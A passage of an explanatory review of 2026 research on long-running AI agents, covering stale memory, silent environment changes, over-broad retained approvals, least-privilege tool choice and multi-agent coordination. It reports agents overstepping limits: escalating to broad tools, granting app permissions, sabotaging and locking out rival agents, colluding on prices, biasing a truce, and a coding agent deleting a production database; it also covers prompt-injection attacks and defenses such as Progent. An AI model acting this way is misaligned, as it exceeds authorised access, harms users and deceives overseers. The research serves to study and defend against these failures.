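The bottom row is the most worrying for agents that resume old work, because unfinished tasks usually depend on old assumptions. For example, a stored reminder to get the bike serviced before Monday depends on the user still planning to ride on Monday. The model usually identified the fact as out of date when asked, but it rarely objected when a request depended on that fact.

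The scores may be somewhat harsh. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The model has to conclude that the user has moved away, though a careful person might think the user is on holiday. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact percentages.

### Correct context that the agent ignores

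*Remember When It Matters*, a July 2026 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, describes agents that learn a requirement early in a task and later violate it, or repeat a command that has already failed, although the information may still be in their context window. The researchers tested a second agent whose only job is to remind the working agent. At each step, the reminder agent reads the last eight messages, updates its own notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and then either sends a short reminder or stays silent.

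In one test, a customer asking an airline for compensation claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as an ordinary member. The working agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when acting on its own, but not when it was reminded to rely on verified records.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 for the reminders and tried two models as the working agent, on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and simulated customer service (τ²-Bench):

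| Test | Working model | Success alone | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains are substantial for Sonnet but small for Opus. On the command-line tasks, the difference for Opus is two tasks out of 85, which could easily be luck.

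It is also unclear how much of Sonnet's gain comes from memory, since the reminders came from a stronger model. When the reminder agent had no notes and could only comment on recent messages, Sonnet still succeeded on 60.8% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 61.2% for the full system in that comparison. The notes did matter for the airline tasks, where Sonnet succeeded on 78% with the full system, 68% with no reminder agent and 62% with a reminder agent that kept no notes. Forcing the agent to send a reminder at every step gave 61.5% overall, so the option of staying silent made little difference to the average.

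The reminder agent sometimes repeated what the working agent already knew, stated a guess too confidently, or raised a needless concern that led to extra checking. A weaker reminder agent can do more harm than good. In a separate set of command-line tasks, an untrained 27-billion-parameter model lowered the working agent's average score from 0.709 to 0.693, although training later raised it to 0.734. Reminders can also be outdated if the notes they rely on are outdated.

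### Do longer windows and better memory solve the problem?

Some of these failures should become rarer as context windows grow. A larger window postpones the first summary, and in the handoff study all three successors had their highest success rates when they received the complete log. Better models also help. In Chao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

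But many of the errors occurred when nothing relevant was missing. In that test, the models that read the conversations directly always had both the old and the new remark in their context window, because the researchers shortened only irrelevant material when a conversation was too long. *Governance Decay* (2026) discusses related work by Gamage, who found that agents increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation gets longer and attributed this to the model's attention being spread too thinly. A larger context window would allow even longer conversations.

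Adding memory software usually didn't improve scores. Chao and colleagues tested five memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The systems scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, and only one, LightMem, beat the 8.7% that the same model scored when it read the conversation itself. For questions that assumed the old fact, LightMem's search retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but its answers were still wrong in 99% of those cases.

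Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each summary so that the agent could look up anything it had lost, but this did not improve task scores. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that replacing the history with a summary made agents worse at recognising that a task was finished and changed how they responded to recent events. The experiments could not fully separate lost information from information that the agent failed to use.

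Memory systems work better when they identify which old facts to retire as soon as new ones arrive. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0% on a test they also designed. The prototype still scored only 32% and 43% on requests for a plan. *PACMI* (2026) takes a similar approach by recording which memories depend on which, so that a change to one can invalidate others, and it keeps the old versions as history. There is probably much room for improvement, because research has concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it, according to Ding and colleagues' classification of 435 works.

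Even a perfect memory would still miss changes that nobody recorded.

### Preparing work during idle time

An agent can also use the time between requests to prepare for the next one. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called ProAct, described in *Anticipate and Learn*, that predicts what the user will probably need, looks up the relevant information and stores it. After scheduling a project review, for example, it might collect progress figures and open risks. ProAct then shows the user the material immediately, keeps it for a later reply or files it silently, depending on whether the expected benefit justifies an interruption.

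The researchers tested ProAct on 200 fictional scenarios. Compared with an agent that only answered requests, it needed 14.8% fewer turns to cover everything the user needed, and users had to ask 11.7% fewer questions. The share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. Most of the reduction in turns came from predicting the user's needs. An agent that searched during idle time without predicting them saved only 0.9% of turns, although it processed about 70,000 extra tokens per scenario. ProAct processed about 112,000, and giving it a larger search budget steadily increased its token use but did not steadily reduce the user's effort.

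Like a reminder or a draft, this kind of preparation is safer than acting, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can still push low-value material or compete with the answer to the user's actual question. Their scenarios also leave out the main danger of resuming old work, which is that a briefing prepared early in an office could be out of date by the time the user needs it. Each scenario uses a fixed list of facts, so the briefings ProAct prepared early were still correct when the user needed them.

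### Tests in which the world changes

A few benchmarks released in 2026 do change the agent's environment while it isn't working. *ClawMark* (2026) contains 100 office tasks that each last two to six simulated working days, with email, a calendar, files, a spreadsheet and a knowledge base. Some of these change between days without notice to the agent. In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage, and someone overwrites the table of rates overnight.

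Agents failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed a silent change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. On the tasks that lasted three days, six of the seven models did worse on the second day, when the first changes arrived. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 80.6 to 69.0 out of 100. The second day also brought different work, so the changes may not account for the whole drop. The best model completed 20% of tasks without failing any checks.

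*VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests agents in conditions closer to those of an always-on agent. Its 200 tasks, such as handling a family trip, a rental dispute or a renovation, run for a median of 29 simulated days. Of its 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 are silent changes, such as an airline marking a flight as delayed without telling anyone. The agent finds out only if it checks the booking again.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models, with 32.5 points out of 100, and the weakest scored 21.1. The models routinely missed unannounced changes and seldom rechecked their environment unless prompted. Every model did worse late in a task than early in it. Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks due in the first third of a task and 37.7% of those due in the last third. Tasks that covered more days were no harder on average, so elapsed time alone doesn't explain the decline.

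The scores come from a median of 58 checks per task, with extra weight on the safety and consistency checks. Many of the failed checks required the agent to keep records in a particular form. The scores therefore do not mean that agents mishandle two-thirds of everyday errands.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) presents 352 tasks in 18 environments where rules, permissions, resources, the location of information or the available tools change partway through a series of tasks. Because it separates these kinds of change, it could help show whether an agent that notices a cancelled flight would also notice that a colleague has lost the authority to approve a payment.

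All of these experiments use simulated worlds that compress a month into a few dozen steps by cutting out the quiet periods. *VibeLifeBench* also makes every key fact discoverable through the agent's tools, so an agent that checked everything would have found the delayed flight. This makes the task easier than working in a real organisation, which may have no record of such a change.

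## Experiments on permissions that are too broad or last too long

An agent with complete and current information can still do serious damage if its permissions are broader than its task requires. In 2026, researchers measured how agents get more access than they need and how much useful work narrower permissions block.

### Five ways to get the scope wrong

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants an agent to read one supplier's invoices from March. Every permission in the table lets the agent do this, but each allows more than the task requires, in a different way.

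| What is wrong | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Too many actions | Change and delete the invoices as well as read them |
| Too much data | Read every supplier's invoices, and the payroll |
| Wrong environment | Work in the live accounts when a copy would do |
| Too long a life | Still read the invoices in September |
| Reuse for another purpose | Use the invoices later to negotiate with a rival supplier |

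An administrator who reads the permission can spot extra actions, extra data or a missing expiry date. Reuse for another purpose is harder to spot because the permission itself stays the same.

### How approval of one command becomes approval of many

Coding agents work largely by running commands, and they usually ask the user before running a risky one. To avoid asking again, the software may store the user's "allow" as a retained approval. The approval's scope depends on how much of the original command the software stores.

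Suppose a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, permanently approves the command `chmod 644 note.txt`, which lets the note's owner edit it and everyone else only read it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that Gemini CLI keeps only the first word and stores a rule that allows `chmod` commands in general. The agent could then use `chmod` to make a payroll file readable by everyone on the machine without asking the user.

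The researchers traced approvals through the source code of eight coding agents, mostly in versions released in August and September 2026. They checked their reading of the code by changing one detail of an approved action at a time and seeing whether the agent asked for approval again. Four of the agents turn an approval into a rule that later tasks can reuse. Of the others, Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands keeps approvals within one conversation, and Aider has no reusable approvals.

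To see how quickly permissions accumulate, the researchers collected the approvals that ordinary programming tasks would produce. They then counted how many new actions that normally need a prompt would pass without one.

| Agent | What a retained approval covers | New actions that pass after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command with the same first word | 84% |
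| Codex | Any command that begins the same way | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, matches commands more loosely than OpenCode, but their results were almost the same because the result also depends on how similar new work is to old work. An always-on agent that does much the same job every week would probably accumulate permissions faster than in these experiments.

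Codex's stored rules also apply outside the project and session in which the user approved the command. They record how the command begins, but not the task, the project or the user's reason. `python3 runner.py` runs whatever that file contains, so the same command can do something different in another project. In tests on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, attacks succeeded 24.9 percentage points more often on average when the agents had retained approvals than when they had none.

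### Agents that choose more access than they need

Agents also choose which of their permissions to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete it. To check a calendar, for instance, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

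The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. It fails a task if it uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B failed 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%.

Errors made the better models less careful. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. The scoring is strict, since a person might also use the administrator's tool after two others had failed. But an always-on agent will also meet such errors at night, when waiting an hour would often be better and nobody is there to suggest it.

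GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did worst on tasks where the broad tool made a lasting change and a temporary one would have been enough, failing 16.5% and 6.6% of them respectively. *FORTIS*, another benchmark from 2026, reports that models treat a missing optional feature as authorisation to use a more powerful tool that has it.

General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both became much better at it. One model's failure rate on ToolPrivBench then fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling a model to prefer narrow tools helped at first but less so after errors. Training models specifically to choose narrow tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

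An agent that operates a phone can also widen an app's permissions by tapping "Allow". *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes 1,072 trials in which a permission request appeared while an agent was using an Android app. Some requests were necessary, such as a clock app's request to send notifications so that an alarm could go off. Others offered a minor convenience, had little to do with the task, or carried a high privacy risk. For example, the clock app requested the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The agent should refuse such requests or ask the user.

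In a further experiment, the researchers kept the wording of a request the same and changed only the current task and the app that appeared to be asking. The table shows how often the four models together tapped "Allow":

| Current task | Calendar asks | PiMusic, a music app, asks |
|---|---|---|
| Using Calendar | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Using PiMusic | 9 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

It is reasonable to distrust a music app that interrupts a calendar task, but the models' responses also differed sharply. When Calendar interrupted the music task, Gemini 3 Flash accepted all 8 requests and GPT-5 refused all 8, so a user's privacy could depend heavily on which model is running.

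The paper suggests that agents accept unnecessary requests so they can clear the dialog and finish the task. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they show only that the task and the requesting app affect the decision, not why. Changing the agents' instructions reduced unnecessary approvals in some models, but sometimes led them to refuse necessary requests. A mistaken "Allow" may matter long after the task because the app keeps the permission until somebody revokes it.

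### Changed instructions under the same permissions

An agent can start doing more without approval even if its permissions stay the same. Before every task, most personal agents read standing instructions, such as to show initiative or to ask before sharing anything. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), by the developers of the personal health assistant Kicker, tests how changes to such instructions affect Kicker's behaviour. "RSI" stands for "recursive self-improvement", which here means only revising the instructions.

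In the tests, the assistant could read email and save drafts but not send anything. The developers wrote two deliberately risky changes to its instructions. One encouraged it to accept reasonable offers and report briefly. The other also pressed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and avoid further questions. The test emails were meant to get the assistant to reveal private information or agree to something on its owner's behalf.

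With the original instructions, an assistant running on the small model Qwen3-14B broke the rules in 21 of 140 trials. This rose to 39 with the first change and 55 with the second. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had at most one violation under either change. Violations included misleading reports as well as unauthorised disclosures and commitments. Instructions can therefore greatly affect how often some models break the rules, but the changes were worse than a careful developer would make, so these counts can't be used to predict the effect of an ordinary update.

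In one case, an email claimed that the owner had to forward a medical visit summary to a benefits company to get a reimbursement. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted a message containing the private details in two of three trials with risky instructions. In all three trials with repaired instructions, it summarised the emails and asked the owner before forwarding anything.

To address this, the developers test each proposed change against the current instructions, attempt a repair if it fails, and keep the current version if no repair passes. This procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the risky changes, 12 because of violations and 8 because the assistant became less useful. In a separate test, a repair cut GPT-5.6 Luna's violations from 9 in 84 trials to none and increased the number of tasks the model completed safely. A rule the developers wrote by hand did equally well, so a clear rule may be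 enough when they already know what to forbid.

Giving an agent instructions does not replace enforcing its permissions. The assistant had read-only access to a mailbox, but its software still passed on a request to write a draft, and only the simulated email provider stopped it. The software should have rejected the request before it reached the provider.

### Permissions that end with the task

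The most direct remedy for a permission that lasts too long is to end it when the reason for it ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never have.

In one example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it needs the second file, it requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a temporary permission. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that permission and refuses any further attempt to use it. This limits what the agent can do later, but the agent still remembers what it read.

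Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the task. Afterwards, the version without withdrawal allowed all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while PORTICO refused all 10. In six further cases, where the reuse would have made a forbidden change to a file, the version without withdrawal allowed all six changes and PORTICO allowed none.

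Agents finished less of their work under this protection. In one group of tests, they completed 161 of 185 attempts under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In another, using real software projects, they completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when permissions stayed in force. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and some agents never asked for a new one. These failures are visible as unfinished work, whereas a leftover permission may go unnoticed until something uses it.

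Tasks in Santos-Grueiro's experiments had clear endings, such as a passing test. An agent following up on a supplier's late delivery has no such signal, and it is unclear whether its task ends when the supplier replies, when the goods arrive or when the firm pays. Other work may also be under way when a permission ends. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to account for actions the system has already admitted. It also points out that PORTICO's guarantee assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the tool catalogue describes each tool's effects correctly.

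A permission can also become unsuitable before the task ends if the agent changes. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failed test. It might later save an untrusted instruction in its memory, add a tool that uses the internet or pass work to another agent. The same permission would then apply to a different agent from the one the user approved. Zhang and Zhang use the term "authorization continuity" for the problem of deciding when a permission still holds after such changes.

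Their proposal sets two limits when the user grants the permission. One is a list of changes that the permission can survive. If the agent changes in any other way, the system suspends the permission before the next protected action. The other is a ceiling on what the agent may ever do under it:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means an action must be in both sets. Suppose a firm's ceiling allows an agent to read invoices, draft reminders and send them, but not to make payments. The agent might start with drafting only and be allowed to send after fifty good drafts. A thousand good drafts would not let it pay anyone, because only the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on this limit because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, and a record of good work does not show that it would resist a malicious email.

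They prove that no action can exceed the ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that correctly assesses the action's effects. They have not yet measured how much useful work the system would interrupt. Lowering the ceiling would increase protection but also make the agent ask for permission more often. The proof also does not show that the user wants every action below the ceiling, so an agent could stay within its limits and still send a reminder to the wrong supplier.

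### Reusing approvals within limits

Asking users to approve every action would prevent unwanted reuse of earlier approvals but make an agent tedious to use. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes Conleash, which lets users reuse an approval within boundaries. One of the paper's examples of the risks of broad access is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups.

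Conleash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and whether the action reads, changes or deletes anything. If an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices, the user can approve one file, the whole folder or something wider. Later searches inside the approved area go ahead without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one. Users can also write rules in ordinary language that later approvals cannot override, such as "never send files outside this project".

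On 984 partly synthetic sequences of actions, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless actions pass without an extra prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. When the researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, Conleash caught 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary. The usual "Always Allow" setting caught none, and Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model checks for dangerous actions, caught six. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary and Auto mode was designed for a different purpose.

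Conleash cannot yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", so it narrows what a retained approval covers but doesn't make the approval expire. It also uses a language model to describe each action, which takes nearly five seconds and can go wrong.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; developed further in a 2026 revision), a language model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. For instance, the agent may send Slack messages, but only to Alice. Anything the rules do not allow is forbidden. The model can propose new rules as the agent gets more information, and a conventional program checks each proposal. New rules take effect automatically if they only narrow the agent's permissions, but a person must approve any that allow something new.

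In tests where hostile instructions were hidden in the agent's data, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions in these tests. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval.

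Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Progent independently, using only the rules it wrote at the start of each task. At most 0.9% of attacks succeeded. When approvals covered every use of a tool, between 11% and 35% of attacks succeeded against the four most affected models. Limiting each approval to an exact resource, such as one file or recipient, reduced that to between 1% and 4%. Limiting approvals to the current task stopped every attack, but the user had to approve the same action again in each new task.

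*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and warns that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. Progent has an approval step for updates that expand permissions, which addresses the risk from updates if the person approving them notices the problem.

### Whether people read the prompts

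Several of these remedies rely on a person to approve exceptions. A common objection is that people who see frequent prompts learn to click "Allow" without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. In a user study by Li and colleagues, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The study was small and its participants already used AI agents, but their answers suggest that prompts often protect users less than their designers intended.

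Limiting what "Always Allow" grants helps if people are going to click it. Participants chose it for 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. But each of Conleash's approvals had a boundary, and the agent still had to ask before going beyond it. Retained approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, which spared participants many prompts.

People could also decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending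 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything and 14.5 points less than the model. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions, so the weaker protection allowed little extra useful work. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them.

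People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 because the person approved them at the prompt and 15 because of an "allow" rule.

The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, but was more likely to approve unwanted actions, so fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. People may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out dangerous actions, but the study was not designed to test that. Eighteen prompts in one sitting may also be too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over months of use.

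Agent systems should keep approval prompts despite approval fatigue, but should not rely on them alone. Participants who were asked to approve each action all saw 18 prompts, and that group still blocked the most unwanted actions. Limits that do not depend on anyone's attention can also block many unwanted actions, as Progent's result with automatic approval suggests. The remaining prompts should then be few enough to read and specific enough to show what new access the agent is requesting.

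Proactive agents make this harder because they may ask for permission when the user is asleep or has forgotten the task. An "ask" rule then leaves the work waiting until morning, and the person who answers may know less about why the task stopped than the agent's notes record.

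## Experiments on agents coordinating without a person between them

Permission limits and approval prompts apply to each agent separately. Two agents can each stay within their permissions and still undo each other's work, because neither agent's permissions depend on what the other is trying to do. People who share a server or a budget usually discover such conflicts by talking. Researchers have tested what agents do when nobody has told them about one another, and what happens when one agent passes bad information to the next.

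### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a test in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one server. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. At the start, no agent knew the others existed. Each group worked for four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

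Suppose one agent installs a Rust version of a program and another replaces it with a TypeScript version. The Rust agent finds its version gone and puts it back, which looks to the TypeScript agent like somebody undoing its work. Neither has seen the other's instruction, so each time one restores its version, the other has more reason to suspect interference.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by shutting down competing programs, taking away access and disguising their own software.

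Some episodes ended by force, with one agent locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, or the three agreed on a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

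The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes truces reached after one agent had locked the others out. Agents running the Mythos models often did this and restored access later. On a real server, the lockout could have interrupted colleagues or customers before access was restored.

Agents that reach a truce may also be making a decision that their users should have made. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and let the winner keep the server. In its reasoning, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions without asking those users.

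Anthropic suspects that a successful truce depends on considering how other agents will react and on recognising when to stop and defer to a person. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and the test did not vary these two abilities separately.

### How far the staged conflict generalises

The instructions guaranteed a conflict, so the test cannot show how often agents get into one. It does show that ordinary instructions can cause sabotage without an attacker or a malicious user. The models can also be usefully compared, since they all faced the same situation.

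But the situation was unusually bad, because the agents had administrator access, which let them lock each other out, and nobody had told them about each other. Anthropic does not report a version with narrower access, a shared message board or an instruction to look for other users first, any of which might have prevented much of the escalation. All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, so the results do not show how Mythos 5 would fare against an agent that never agrees to a truce.

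Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but it does not say how many cases it saw. Data from software projects suggest that agents' work often overlaps. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's pull request. When the researchers tried to merge 716 overlapping pairs, 167 (23%) changed the same text in incompatible ways. They chose the pairs to include many from different agents, so this percentage is not an estimate for all projects. Most of these conflicts were probably much milder than conflicts between agents with opposite goals, since a developer can often keep both changes after some editing.

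### Larger groups

Anthropic got its most favourable result on a task that agents could divide easily. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

Using the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group processed 27 million tokens, while the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The experiment therefore shows that a large group could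 choose its own targets, specialise and keep finding flaws at a steady rate, but not that coordination made the search more efficient.

If one agent misses a flaw, that does not hinder another agent's search. Software development is harder to divide because its parts depend on each other. In a second test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic tried three sets of instructions, including one that put a "CEO" agent in charge. The choice of instructions made little difference, and the games were consistently bad.

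The groups failed to coordinate in different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while also working substantially on shared files, a difference that the merge rate alone would not reveal.

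Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. Matching choices like these are a nuisance in a code repository, but they can disable a shared service. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for one agent, but when every agent does it, nearly all the requests are wasted. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

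Agents can also cooperate against the interests of everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching the public listings.

### When one agent knows the decisive fact

Groups can also make bad decisions while cooperating. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The group could choose correctly only if agents recognised that their own information mattered and the others gave it enough weight.

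Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models chose correctly in 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could work out the answer, but most groups failed to combine their information.

A business could easily create the same problem by giving each agent its own files. In the earlier supplier example, one agent might know that the firm has postponed its switch to a new supplier, while three others have notes about closing the old account. A vote among the four could make closing the account look better supported than it is.

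Making agents trust each other more would help here, but it would also make them easier to mislead. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent needs to judge which reports to trust, which is easier if it can check them against other information.

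### How a wrong assumption spreads

Agents can also pass on errors without disagreement or deception. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deliberately damaging messages between agents, a method called fault injection. The study ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, discussion forums, programming and office work. In a typical team, a planner sent a request to a worker, the worker passed its evidence to a verifier, and another agent made the final decision.

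Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. The researchers also examined whether anything signalled a problem when the fault occurred. They had complete records for 8,335 failures, and 20.7% of these were silent, meaning that the team carried on without an immediate warning. The type of fault made a large difference:

| What happened to the message | Failures without an immediate warning |
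|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in place of a current one | 10.0% |
| A request never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrived, or missed its deadline | 0% |

Software can detect a missing message because the receiving agent is left waiting, but a message with a missing part can pass for a complete one. In one trial, three required pieces of evidence disappeared from a report about a forum, and the verifier accepted what remained. The final answer was correct, but the task counted as a failure because the evidence no longer supported it. The failure rates therefore include some cases in which a user would have received the right answer.

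Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of organising a team. Teams with only one route for the worker's evidence succeeded in about 3% of the trials with faults. A team that also sent the evidence directly to the final decision-maker succeeded in 53%. This comparison favours the second route because five of the six faults in the main test affected the handoff it bypassed. When a fault occurred before the two routes separated, the second route made almost no difference.

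In a matched comparison, adding a second route rescued 19% to 27% of the failed trials, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. Even a better model cannot use evidence it does not receive. The second route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of trials with it and 17.6% with a single chain.

An earlier study by Huang et al., *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seems to conflict with the newer one about which layout is best. It found that hierarchical teams were the most resilient. When the researchers introduced mistakes into agents' responses, these teams' performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other layouts. However, the two agents below the leader could exchange messages and perhaps correct each other, while the supervisor in the newer study depended on a single worker. Whether an agent has another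 way to discover the mistake probably matters more than what the layout is called.

Checking a message helps if the agent can then get better information. In one set of trials with a single chain, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. The check raised successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 when the fault affected only the first delivery, but no trials succeeded when it also affected the replacement. A second copy of a false report is no more accurate than the first, so the agent has to return to the original source or find an independent one.

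Outside evidence is most useful where a team of agents is most vulnerable. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to false information and used this to predict where errors would spread. Retrieving evidence for the agent the method selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The tests used question-answering tasks and open models from one family, so the gain may differ for agents that send emails or change databases.

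Shared memory can make an error last much longer. As Wang and colleagues describe, an agent may save a false assumption from something it reads. Another agent may then act on that assumption in an outside system, and restoring the agents' own state will not reverse the change. By then, the second agent may have no record of where the assumption came from.

### Task locks and clear ownership

A task lock is a record that an agent is already working on a task, so that other agents can avoid it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents at Anthropic used these locks while writing a 100,000-line program. Before starting a task, an agent created a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the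 others' and deleted the file.

The locks worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. They stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge task. Every agent reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The locks became useful again only after a person, Carlini, found a way to divide the work. He compiled most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for different bugs.

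Locks on tasks would probably not have prevented the conflict over the server either. "Rewrite the program in Rust" and "rewrite the program in TypeScript" look like separate tasks, so each agent could have claimed its own. A lock on the program itself would have stopped the second agent from starting, but somebody would still have had to choose the language. Agents need to be able to identify and contact that person easily.

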